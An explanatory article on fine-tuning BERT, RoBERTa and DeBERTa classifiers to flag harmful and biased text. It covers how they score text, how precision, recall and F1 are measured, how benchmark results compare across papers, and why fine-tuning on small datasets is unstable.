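# Fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa classifiers for flagging harmful and biased text

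## How an encoder classifier flags text, and how its flags are scored

An encoder classifier is a language model that reads a whole text at once and scores it for each of a few labels, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Most encoder classifiers descend from BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models with the same general design. Both change how the model is trained, and DeBERTa also changes how the network handles word order. All three are much smaller than the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. The common version of BERT has 110 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while an LLM usually has billions. Their small size makes it practical to run them on every comment or prompt that passes through a service. Moderators and researchers use them to flag text, which means predicting that it belongs to a class someone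 considers a problem. A classifier can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one, and published results differ on which error these models make more often.

### From a sentence to a flag

*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of automatic moderators, uses the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools" as an example of harm without a slur. The statement comes from ToxiGen, a collection of test statements about minority groups. Its reference label is positive, which means that a classifier should flag it.

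BERT first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole, while a rarer one such as "flightless" becomes "flight" and "less". In front of the sentence goes an extra token called CLS, for "classification", which stands for no word at all. Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 768 numbers that encodes the token, its position, and which of two texts it belongs to. (The last part is useful when the input is a question and its answer.)

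The vectors pass through 12 encoder layers. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of information from all the tokens, including those before and after it. GPT-style models exclude the tokens that come after it. After the last layer, the CLS vector can carry information from the whole text, and *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) uses it as the summary of that text.

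One small new layer turns that summary into a score. It multiplies each of the 768 numbers in the CLS vector h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

z = w · h + b

A sigmoid function then squeezes z into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this same formula to detect biased wording from the CLS vectors of BERT and RoBERTa. If z is 0.4 for the sentence about schools, the score is 0.60. Finally, the classifier compares the score with a threshold, 0.5 by default, and flags the sentence because 0.60 is higher. If z were −0.4, the score would be 0.40 and the sentence would not be flagged.

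Devlin and colleagues' output layer instead has one row of weights per label and a softmax, which turns the z values into scores that add up to 1. With two labels, the result is the same as a sigmoid of the difference between the two z values. Either way, the output layer adds only 1,536 weights for two labels to the model's 110 million. Some encoder classifiers don't use the CLS vector. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a DeBERTa-based moderator for chatbots, also called GLiGuard, that takes the names of the labels as part of its input and scores the vector at a marker in front of each name.

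### What pretraining gives and what fine-tuning changes

Pretraining gives the 110 million parameters their first useful values and needs no labels. Devlin and colleagues took 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the surrounding words. Predicting them well requires learning a good deal about grammar and which words go together. They also trained the network to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. Pretraining does not teach the network which text a moderator would want flagged, and Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence before fine-tuning.

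Fine-tuning continues the training on labelled examples of one task. For each example, the training program computes a penalty called cross-entropy, which is −ln(score) if the text is a positive and −ln(1 − score) if it is not. A positive with a score of 0.95 gets a penalty of 0.05, one with 0.60 gets 0.51, and one with 0.10 gets 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most to the total. The program then slightly adjusts all the parameters, old and new, to lower the penalty. Three passes over the data were enough for Devlin and colleagues on their standard set of language tasks. Training does not set the threshold for flagging a text, so somebody has to choose it afterwards.

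*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) measured how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contribute. On a task with about 70,000 examples, classifying film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, pretrained BERT without fine-tuning got 49.1% right, no better than guessing. Fine-tuning from random weights, with no pretraining, reached 80.5%, and both stages together reached 92%. On a task with 2,700 examples, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning reached only 52.7% from random weights, compared with 64.6% from pretrained weights. Datasets of harmful text are often closer to the smaller size.

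Kovaleva and colleagues also found that the last two layers changed most on nearly all their tasks. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) also found that the change was mainly in the top layers, and that the model kept its linguistic knowledge. Fine-tuning had a weaker effect on sentences outside the training data's domain, so a classifier trained on one forum may not do as well on another.

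### What the classifiers look for

The oldest of the common tasks is flagging hate and toxicity on social media and in comment sections. Yue (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studies 1.25 million comments on news articles. A comment is a positive if at least half of its human raters called it toxic, and the share of positives, called the prevalence, is 7.6%. Many studies of this kind relied on Perspective, a Google scoring service that closes at the end of 2026. Yue includes several BERT-type classifiers among the alternatives to it.

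Guard models do the newer job of screening the prompts people send to chatbots and the answers they get back. Many are fine-tuned LLMs. Those that Zaratiana and colleagues compare with GLiGuard have 7 to 27 billion parameters, while GLiGuard has 0.3 billion. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned encoders from the recent Ettin family to recognise harmful answers. Their training labels came from a majority vote of seven automatic judges, so a "positive" is an answer that most of those models labelled harmful.

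Biased wording is subtler. Chen and colleagues use BABE, a dataset of 3,700 sentences from 14 US news outlets. Five trained annotators labeled the sentences as biased or not, but their agreement was only 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement limits how closely any classifier can match the labels. For *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (Landi, Alleva and colleagues, 2026), clinicians sorted passages from patient notes into stigmatizing, privileging and neutral.

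Those three classes are mutually exclusive, so the task is single-label. The softmax gives the classes scores that sum to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) uses DeBERTa in the same way to sort chat from online games into six classes, from "non-toxic" to "extremism". A multi-label classifier applies a separate sigmoid to each label and decides yes or no for each, so it can flag a comment as both an insult and a threat, or as neither. The widely used Jigsaw dataset has six such labels for 159,571 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. Most of the comments are harmless, so the average is 0.2 labels per comment, according to *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026).

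The difference affects how many texts get a flag. Suppose a single-label model gives a comment 0.40 for "non-toxic", 0.35 for "insult" and 0.25 for "threat". It labels the comment "non-toxic", although the two toxic labels total 0.60. In a multi-label system, thresholds determine which labels apply, and they can differ between labels. *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps any label that RoBERTa scores above 0.5, whereas *@GrokSet* (2026) runs Detoxify, a ready-made toxicity classifier, with thresholds of 0.6 for obscenity and 0.9 for threats and insults.

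### Three sets of data

Developers divide their labelled texts into three parts. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set (or development set) to choose the learning rate, the threshold and the checkpoint, which is a saved state of the model from some point in training. They hold back the test set until these choices are final, then use it once to measure the result. Landi and colleagues split 1,015 passages from delivery notes 60/20/20. They used the development set to choose the learning rate and batch size and to decide when to stop training, and reported final scores on the test set.

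Developers can choose between training runs that differ only in their random elements, such as the order of the examples and the starting weights of the output layer. A number called the seed fixes these elements. Devlin and colleagues found the large version of BERT unstable on small datasets, so they ran it several times with different random choices and kept the run that did best on validation data. Jeon and colleagues also used validation data to choose their thresholds, from the range 0.1 to 0.9.

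The three parts must not share near-copies. Jeon and colleagues had put every question to up to 16 chatbots, so a random split would have placed the same question in more than one part, and a model could have scored better by remembering it. They kept all answers to a question in the same part. Another problem is distribution shift, a difference between the texts a model learned from and those it is used on. Landi and colleagues tested for it by adding 275 passages from a hospital in another city.

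### Counting the errors

Say a classifier reads 1,000 comments, of which 80 are positives, and flags 60. The numbers are invented, with a prevalence close to that of Yue's news comments. A confusion matrix sorts the results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| Unproblematic | 12 | 908 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged texts that are positives, 48 of 60, or 0.80. Recall is the share of positives that are flagged, 48 of 80, or 0.60. The false-positive rate is the share of unproblematic texts that are flagged, 12 of 920, or 1.3%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, 95.6%. It is not very informative here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 92%.

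F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.80 × 0.60 / (0.80 + 0.60) = 0.69, which is closer to the lower of the two. Papers also use "F1" for macro F1 and micro F1, so the same 1,000 decisions can be reported as 0.69, 0.83 or 0.96. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. The unproblematic class has an F1 of 0.98, so the macro F1 is 0.83. Micro F1 pools all decisions before computing the score, and over these two classes it equals the accuracy, 0.956.

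Now lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, with the model unchanged.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts flagged | 60 | 110 |
| Positives among them | 48 | 64 |
| Precision | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| F1 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

Lowering the threshold halves the misses and nearly quadruples the false alarms, but F1 barely changes. Each pair of precision and recall values, called an operating point, describes one model's performance at one threshold on one collection of texts.

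AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Jeon and colleagues' two encoders have almost the same AUROC, 0.939 and 0.929, but at their chosen thresholds the smaller one has precision 0.52 and recall 0.58, while the larger one has precision 0.30 and recall 0.85. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text-safety service. On texts about gambling harm, the service's risk score ranked every harmful text above every harmless one, an AUROC of 1.000, but the rule that turned the service's output into flags still missed 14.4% of the harmful texts.

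If a model is well calibrated, 70% of the texts it scores at 0.7 are positives. A common measure of miscalibration sorts the texts into bins by score and averages the gap between the score and the frequency of positives in each bin. *Safety-Flag* reports an average gap of 0.126 for the LLM Qwen2.5-32B.

Recall is harder to measure than precision because someone has to read a random sample of all texts, including unflagged ones, rather than only the texts the system flagged. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured both for the social network Bluesky and found a precision of 0.837 and a recall of 0.222. Reading only the flagged posts would not have revealed that the system missed about 78% of the posts it should have flagged.

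### What "conservative" means

Papers use "conservative" in two opposite ways, for flagging too little and for flagging too much. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, use it for the LLM GPT-4o, which flagged little of their harassment data but was right when it did, with a precision of 100% and a recall of 17%. Zaratiana and colleagues call GLiGuard's reading conservative when it flags a harmless fragment like "Like a gun?". *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) also uses "overly conservative" for decisions that block innocent content.

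Here, a classifier is called conservative if it flags fewer texts than there are positives. This is equivalent to having higher precision than recall, because precision divides the number of correctly flagged texts by the number of flags, while recall divides it by the number of positives. The classifier in the tables is conservative at a threshold of 0.5, where it flags 60 texts and there are 80 positives, but not at 0.3, where it flags 110.

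Precision depends on the share of harmful texts in the collection as well as on the threshold. On English text, the service in *SITO* caught 88.6% of harmful cases and flagged 1.3% of harmless ones. If half the texts are harmful, those rates give a precision of 0.99, well above the recall of 0.886, so the service is conservative. If 5% are harmful, precision falls to 0.78, which is below the recall, and the service is no longer conservative.

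## How BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa differ, and which flags best

When the same team fine-tunes BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on the same labelled texts, RoBERTa usually scores 1 to 2 F1 points (0.01 to 0.02) higher than BERT, and DeBERTaV3, the latest version of DeBERTa, often scores up to 3 points higher than RoBERTa. However, scores for the same model on the same dataset can differ by 8 points or more between papers.

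### What each model changed

BERT is pretrained to predict hidden words (the masked-word task) and to recognise consecutive passages (the next-sentence task). In the masked-word task, the training program picks some tokens and replaces most of them with a mask marker. It swaps some of the others for random words and leaves the rest unchanged, because the marker never appears in the texts that the model will later classify.

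Facebook researchers released RoBERTa in 2019, keeping BERT's network but changing its training. *Language Models for Adult Service Website Text Analysis* (2025) lists the changes: ten times as much text, larger batches, more training steps, a new vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, no next-sentence task, and dynamic masking. Dynamic masking hides a new selection of words each time a passage is used, whereas BERT's developers had prepared ten masked copies of each passage in advance, so the same masks recurred during training. The Facebook team concluded that BERT had not had enough training. Their extra text included news articles and web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, which are closer to what a moderator reads than BERT's books and Wikipedia.

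Microsoft researchers released DeBERTa in 2020. Its main change is to attention, the step that mixes information between tokens. Before the first layer, BERT adds a vector for each token to a vector for its position in the text, combining them into a single vector. In each layer, BERT computes a query and a key from every token's vector. The dot product of token i's query and token j's key determines how much of token j goes into the new vector for token i.

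DeBERTa keeps content and position apart, and it uses the distance between two tokens instead of their places in the text. Its attention score is a sum of three products:

score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j + q_i · r_ij + k_j · s_ji) / √(3d)

Here q_i is the query from the content of token i, and k_j is the key from the content of token j. The vector r_ij is a key for the distance from i to j, s_ji is a query for the distance from j to i, and d is the length of the vectors. The product q_i · k_j depends only on the two tokens' content. The product q_i · r_ij lets token i give more weight to tokens at a certain distance, such as the next word. The product k_j · s_ji lets token j count for more at some distances than at others. As in BERT, a softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

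In the sentence about disabled children and public schools, "not" comes two words before "allowed" and reverses its meaning. If the sentence moves to the end of a long comment, BERT gets different position vectors for both words and must have learned to connect them at those positions too. DeBERTa uses the distance between the words, which is still two.

DeBERTaV3, from 2021, also replaces the masked-word task. A small second network, the generator, fills the gaps with plausible words, and the main network predicts whether each token is the original. In "the judge read the verdict", the generator might replace "read" with "wrote". The main network learns from every token, not only the 15% selected in BERT's training, so it gets more out of the same text. The two networks share a table of word vectors, but the generator's task pushes the vectors of similar words together while the main network's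 task pushes them apart. DeBERTaV3 therefore prevents the main network's training from changing the generator's vectors.

Replaced-token training isn't enough on its own to make a model better at flagging biased wording, even though such wording often uses a loaded word in place of a neutral one. Spinde, Plank and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Media Bias Detection Using Distant Supervision With BABE*, also tested ELECTRA, the model that introduced this training. It scored 0.760 on their news sentences, below BERT's 0.789.

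The main advantage of the most recent encoders is speed. ModernBERT, released in December 2024, saves time by limiting attention to nearby tokens in many of its layers. It also takes up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with 512 for BERT. In 2025, Johns Hopkins researchers released Ettin, which uses much the same recipe in sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They paired each encoder with a GPT-style model trained on the same data. The longer input is useful for chatbot answers and whole articles but makes no difference for single sentences, which average 31 tokens in the data Chen and colleagues used to detect media bias. *xList-Hate* (2026) fine-tunes ModernBERT for hate speech alongside BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

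### ModernBERT and DeBERTaV3 on the same pretraining data

ModernBERT's developers reported better results than DeBERTaV3, but they didn't disclose their training data, so the improvement could have come from the data. To find out, Antoun, Sagot and Seddah (*ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?*, 2025) pretrained a French ModernBERT on the same 275 billion tokens as two existing French models, one built like RoBERTa and one like DeBERTaV3. They tuned the settings for each model and averaged the results of five fine-tuning runs.

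| French task | RoBERTa type | ModernBERT | DeBERTaV3 type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting product reviews (accuracy) | 95.1 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| Recognising paraphrases (accuracy) | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (accuracy) | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.8 |
| Finding names (F1) | 92.0 | 92.0 | 93.4 |
| Answering questions (F1) | 80.4 | 81.3 | 83.0 |

The DeBERTaV3 model did best on every task, although it made only one pass through the training data and ModernBERT made more than three. That single pass took 2,700 GPU-hours, while all of ModernBERT's training took 1,300, partly because ModernBERT uses software optimisations that DeBERTa lacks. ModernBERT was harder to fine-tune. Some of its question-answering runs failed to converge, and its results depended heavily on the learning rate.

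This comparison rules out the pretraining text as the reason for DeBERTaV3's lead. It doesn't separate the effect of DeBERTa's attention from that of its replaced-token training, because the winning model has both. It also doesn't include a flagging task. The closest task is sorting product reviews, which also assigns one of two labels to a short text, and only half a point separates the best model from the worst on it. The larger gaps are on tasks that require working out how parts of a text relate to each other. Flagging an insult that contains a slur is probably more like sorting reviews, while flagging a stereotype without a slur may depend more on how the parts of the text relate.

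### The benchmark of bias against demographic groups

*Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes the most detailed comparison for flagging. It combines 12 English datasets into a collection of 46,781 texts, including hateful posts, stereotypes, and sentences that tie an occupation to a gender. Each classifier has nine outputs, one for each kind of target, such as race, religion, age or disability, and flags a text as biased if at least one output is positive. Many unbiased texts also mention demographic groups, so a classifier can't succeed just by looking for their names. For example, in one pair of texts, a Hispanic professor entered the country illegally in the biased version and is a legal citizen in the unbiased one.

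Majumdar and colleagues used 53% of the texts for training and the rest for testing, and removed 3,657 test texts that were very similar to training texts. They trained every model twice, once with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and once with a reweighted loss that adjusts the penalty for each kind of error according to how common each label is. Each cell below gives the ordinary result first and the reweighted one second. The miss rate is the share of biased texts that the model didn't flag, and macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the nine targets.

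| Model | Parameters | Binary F1 | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Macro F1 | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | 0.908 / 0.920 | 8.2% / 5.0% | 30% / 33% | 0.813 / 0.821 | 13 ms |
| RoBERTa-large | 355M | 0.912 / 0.930 | 9.7% / 3.3% | 22% / 33% | 0.828 / 0.848 | 36 ms |
| DeBERTa-v2-XL | 900M | 0.927 / 0.938 | 7.5% / 4.7% | 20% / 23% | 0.829 / 0.833 | 104 ms |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 435M | 0.920 / 0.935 | 8.3% / 4.4% | 22% / 25% | 0.817 / 0.776 | 56 ms |
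| GPT-2-large | 774M | 0.894 / 0.898 | 11.0% / 2.9% | 30% / 55% | 0.783 / 0.801 | 33 ms |
| GPT-2-XL | 1,500M | 0.901 / 0.912 | 10.8% / 3.8% | 25% / 43% | 0.797 / 0.827 | 82 ms |

DeBERTa-v2-XL is best at telling biased from unbiased text with either loss. It beats RoBERTa-base by about 2 points but takes eight times as long per text. RoBERTa-large with the reweighted loss is best at identifying the target.

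GPT-2, which processes text from left to right, has the lowest binary F1 even at 1.5 billion parameters. With the reweighted loss, however, GPT-2-XL identifies targets slightly better than RoBERTa-base and much better than DeBERTa-v3-large. Majumdar and colleagues' conclusion that encoders consistently outperform GPT-2 therefore holds for the binary task but not for target identification.

The binary F1 scores are inflated because most of the test texts are biased (about 74%, judging from the published error rates and F1 scores). A program that flagged everything would get an F1 of 0.85, so the range from 0.89 to 0.94 covers a good part of the remaining 0.15. The false-positive rates are also high for a moderation tool, since even the best model flags a fifth of the unbiased texts.

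The choice of loss changes the errors more than the choice of encoder does. With the ordinary loss, the four encoders miss between 7.5% and 9.7% of the biased texts. Reweighting the loss cuts RoBERTa-large's misses from 9.7% to 3.3% but raises its false-positive rate from 22% to 33%. These error rates imply that RoBERTa-large flags about 73% of all test texts with the ordinary loss, slightly below the 74% that are biased, and about 80% with the reweighted loss.

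### Why the newer DeBERTa did slightly worse

DeBERTa-v3-large trails DeBERTa-v2-XL by 0.7 points of binary F1 with the ordinary loss and by 0.3 with the reweighted one. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the older model is larger (it has about twice as many parameters), but they didn't compare two DeBERTas of equal size to test whether size explains the gap. That explanation fits the other results, because DeBERTa-v3-large beats RoBERTa-large, which is closer to it in size, by 0.8 points with the ordinary loss and 0.5 with the reweighted one.

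DeBERTa-v3-large's macro F1 fell from 0.817 to 0.776 when the loss was reweighted, although reweighting raised the score of every other model in the table. The model's size can't explain the drop, and Majumdar and colleagues suspect that reweighting made its training unstable. They used the same learning rate for both losses but trained for six passes through the data with the reweighted loss, instead of four, so a different learning rate might have avoided the drop.

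A gap of less than a point could also be due to chance. The study's confidence intervals for binary F1 are about 0.3 points either way, but they come from resampling the test texts and don't account for variation between training runs with different seeds. With the reweighted loss, the intervals of the two DeBERTas overlap. At most, one can conclude that the newer DeBERTa didn't overcome the disadvantage of being half the size of the older one.

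Differences between the 12 datasets are much larger. With the reweighted loss, DeBERTa-v2-XL's binary F1 is 0.77 on StereoSet, the source of the professor example, and 1.00 on BEC-Pro, a set of sentences about gender and occupations. Three of the datasets contribute only biased texts, so false alarms are impossible there, and the model scores at least 0.97 on all three. The average therefore depends heavily on which datasets the researchers included and how many texts they took from each.

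### Hate speech and the Bluesky football study

In most hate speech studies, DeBERTa scores highest, followed by RoBERTa and then BERT. *PersonaHate* (2026) trained all three on synthetic hate speech data and tested them on four benchmarks. The average F1 over five seeds was 0.734 for BERT, 0.746 for RoBERTa and 0.775 for DeBERTaV3.

For *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), the researchers fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on four hate speech datasets, five times each. To imitate a shortage of labels, they held back part of the toxic training examples. RoBERTa's average macro F1 was 0.552 and BERT's was 0.532. RoBERTa was ahead on tweets, on gaming chat from Discord, and on a mix of posts from Twitter and Gab. On Reddit conversations BERT was ahead, 0.616 to 0.610. They also tried two more encoders on the tweets:

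| Encoder | Macro F1 on tweets (racism, sexism or neither) |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0.748 |
| RoBERTa | 0.769 |
| ModernBERT | 0.778 |
| DeBERTaV3 | 0.786 |

The order is the same as in the French experiment, and less than a point separates ModernBERT from DeBERTaV3.

DeBERTa doesn't always have a clear lead over RoBERTa. In *Hate Speech Detection using Large Language Models with Data Augmentation* (2026), the macro F1 scores of RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3 differ by at most one point in all four comparisons on hate speech data.

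In *Hate Speech Detection on Social Media* (2026), Keehnen, Kumova Metin and colleagues wanted to find hateful posts by football fans on the social network Bluesky about the 2024 European Championship. To choose a model, they compared DeBERTa with HateBERT, which is BERT with further pretraining on posts from abusive Reddit communities, and DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with 40% fewer parameters. DeBERTa came last in this comparison, which used MetaHate, a collection that merges 36 English hate speech datasets.

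| Encoder | Macro F1 on MetaHate | Standard deviation over ten folds |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 0.855 | 0.001 |
| DistilBERT | 0.851 | 0.001 |
| DeBERTa | 0.839 | 0.011 |

HateBERT scores highest, but the smallest model, a compressed BERT, is less than half a point behind. Since the compressed BERT had no pretraining on abusive text, this small lead is weak evidence that such pretraining helps. DeBERTa's scores vary about ten times as much as the others', which suggests that some of its training runs went badly. Better settings might have closed its gap with the other models.

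Label errors limit all three models. Keehnen and colleagues checked 600 MetaHate texts by hand and judged 76 of the labels (12.7%) wrong. They then used HateBERT's predictions to find suspicious labels and retrained it without some of them. Accuracy rose from 89.7% to 92.1% when they removed the most suspicious quarter, and to 93.9% when they removed half. Some of that gain may come from an easier test, since the method picks out texts on which the model and the label disagree. Still, both gains are larger than the 1-point gap between the three encoders' accuracies on MetaHate.

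Keehnen and colleagues ran only HateBERT on the football posts, so their study doesn't show which encoder works best on Bluesky. They collected 10,826 posts, labelled some of them by hand and found five that were clearly hateful. The basic HateBERT caught two of the five and gave 131 false alarms. A version trained on cleaned-up text caught three and gave 249 false alarms. Macro F1 was about 0.51 for both, down from 0.855 on MetaHate. With only five hateful posts, a single post changes recall by 20 points, so these results can't show which version is better. They do show that a gap of 1.6 points on MetaHate means little for a collection in which almost nothing is hateful.

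### Five scores for RoBERTa on one dataset

Comparing encoders across papers that use BABE, a set of news sentences that experts labelled for biased wording, means comparing studies with different aims. Spinde and colleagues, who created BABE, published scores for 1,700 of the sentences and for the full 3,700. In *HierBias*, Li, Yan and Dong (2026) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa as baselines for a model that also uses the surrounding article. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders to study how well their decisions can be explained. In *To Bias or Not to Bias*, Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh (2025) released a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base called bias-detector.

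| Study | Sentences | Test method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinde and colleagues | 1,700 | five-fold cross-validation | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Spinde and colleagues | 3,700 | five-fold cross-validation | 0.789 | 0.799 |
| Li, Yan and Dong | 3,700 | 80/10/10 split | 0.741 | 0.763 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2,762 | 70/15/15 split, five seeds | 0.829 | 0.843 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | about 4,120 | five-fold cross-validation | not tested | 0.926 |

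(In cross-validation, the researchers divide the data into equal parts, or folds, and test on each in turn after training on the others.)

In every row with both models, RoBERTa scores 1.0 to 2.2 points higher than BERT, but RoBERTa's score varies by 16 points between rows. Comparing BERT's score from Chen and colleagues with RoBERTa's from Li, Yan and Dong would therefore make BERT look better by almost 7 points.

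The 8-point gap between those two studies' RoBERTa scores could have several causes. One is chance in which sentences ended up in the test set. Li, Yan and Dong tested on only 370 sentences, so chance can move a score near 0.77 by about 4 points either way. Chen and colleagues tested on about 414, which gives a margin of about 3.5 points. Chance alone could produce an 8-point gap, but that is unlikely, and even less likely because Chen and colleagues averaged over five seeds.

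The amount of training data doesn't explain the gap between the two studies' scores, since Chen and colleagues got the higher score with 1,933 training sentences, compared with about 2,960 for Li, Yan and Dong. The training settings don't explain much of it either. Both studies report a learning rate of 0.00002, and their batch sizes and numbers of passes work out at about 480 updates for Chen and colleagues and 460 for Li, Yan and Dong. However, Li, Yan and Dong report these settings for their own model. If they tuned the baselines less carefully, as often happens, that could account for part of the gap.

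The other possible explanation is the selection of sentences. Chen and colleagues say they removed sentences from the larger class until the two were equal, which left 1,381 biased and 1,381 unbiased sentences, or 2,762 in total. But BABE was already almost balanced, at 49.3% biased and 50.7% unbiased according to Spinde and colleagues, so balancing it should have left about 3,645 sentences and hardly affected the macro F1. Nearly 900 more sentences are missing for some other reason. If they were harder than average, perhaps because the annotators disagreed about them, the remaining test would be easier.

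Chen and colleagues also note that all their models beat the original BERT score of 0.762, but that score is for the 1,700-sentence subset. The original score for all 3,700 sentences is 0.789, which reduces their BERT-base's lead from 7 points to 4.

Ghosh and colleagues' score of 0.926 may instead come from testing their model on sentences it was trained on. The model is an ordinary RoBERTa-base, and their results table also includes Spinde and colleagues' RoBERTa at 0.799. They write that they fine-tuned the model on the full dataset and then evaluated it with cross-validation. Unless they retrained it for each fold, it had already learned from the test sentences. Their significance tests show a difference from an earlier model that is too large for chance, but such tests can't detect this kind of leak. Li, Yan and Dong list the same bias-detector at 0.831, 9 points lower than in the original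 paper. That is still 7 points above the plain RoBERTa-base in their table, which is the same kind of network fine-tuned on the same dataset.

### How much the choice of encoder matters

A larger version of the same encoder, like a newer design, does not always perform better. On BABE, Chen and colleagues' BERT-large scored 1.7 points below BERT-base, while RoBERTa-large scored 0.6 above RoBERTa-base. In the demographic benchmark, RoBERTa-large gained 0.4 points of binary F1 over RoBERTa-base with the ordinary loss and 0.9 with the reweighted one. The smaller of Jeon and colleagues' two Ettin encoders was slightly better at ranking harmful chatbot answers than the larger one.

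Adding labelled text improves scores about as much as switching to a better encoder. In Spinde and colleagues' tests, going from 1,700 to 3,700 labelled sentences added 2.7 points for BERT and 2.4 for RoBERTa. When Li, Fillies and Paschke restored the toxic examples they had held back, BERT gained 1.6 points on average and RoBERTa 2.4. When they used computer-generated toxic examples instead, BERT reached 0.552, the same score RoBERTa had achieved without the generated examples.

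DeBERTaV3 is a sensible first choice for short texts if a few more points of F1 justify the extra computing time, and RoBERTa-base is an alternative that takes less. But a team with time for only one improvement will often gain more from correcting labels or adjusting the loss than from changing the encoder. Even a 5-point gap between two encoders is poor evidence that one is better if the scores come from different papers.

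## Training on a few hundred or a few thousand labelled texts

A few thousand labelled texts are usually enough to fine-tune an encoder classifier, and sometimes a few hundred are. But with so little data, some training runs learn nothing, and a small test set often can't distinguish a good classifier from a mediocre one.

### Why a few labels can be enough

The network learns a good deal about language in pretraining, so the labelled texts only have to teach it which of the differences it already represents separate harmful or biased texts from others.

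How well a model performs after training on so few examples depends on the task. In *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, and it then correctly classified 89.7% of new sentences as favourable or unfavourable. Earlier published scores for the same model trained on all 67,000 sentences are 92.5% and 93.2%, only about 3 points higher. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence supports another, contradicts it or does neither, training on 1,000 examples gave only 52.2% accuracy.

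### Runs that learn nothing

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four tasks. Runs on the same task differed only in two random seeds, one for the output layer's starting weights and one for the order of the examples. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.3 points on film reviews and 6.9 points on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has 2,500 examples. The two seeds contributed about equally to the variation.

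Part of this spread came from runs that scored about the same as always picking the most common label, a failure called majority-class collapse. In most moderation data the most common label is "not harmful", so a collapsed classifier flags nothing but still has high accuracy. If most texts in the data are labelled harmful or biased, it flags everything.

Recall can vary widely between random seeds. For *Persuasion Index* (2026), researchers trained RoBERTa with ten seeds on the same data splits. On one dataset, recall averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.26, and one run found no positives.

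Even successful runs disagree about individual texts. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, trained BERT-large with ten seeds to recognise paraphrases. The models had a mean F1 of 0.893 with a standard deviation of only 0.012, but two models gave different answers on an average of 9% of the test pairs. A moderation team that retrains its classifier with a new seed could get the same F1 but a noticeably different set of flagged comments.

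No random seed is known to give reliably good results. Dodge and colleagues found some starting weights that did well on several tasks, but *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds, including the popular 42, and found none that was consistently better.

### The dispute over the cause

Before 2020, researchers mostly blamed failed fine-tuning runs on small datasets or on the loss of what the network had learned in pretraining. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) tested both explanations in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT*. The models from their failed runs had lost some of their language knowledge, but they hadn't learned the new task either. Their training loss stayed near 0.69 (−ln(0.5)), the value produced by giving every text a score of 0.5. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that training had failed first and that this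 failure had damaged the pretrained knowledge.

To test the effect of dataset size, they drew 1,000 examples from each of three tasks and trained with 25 seeds. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed than with the full datasets. They then trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as on the full data (a step is one update of the parameters, here after every 16 examples). No runs failed on two of the tasks, and only one failed on the third. The extra steps made failures rare but didn't make up for having fewer labelled examples, as scores were still lower than with the full data.

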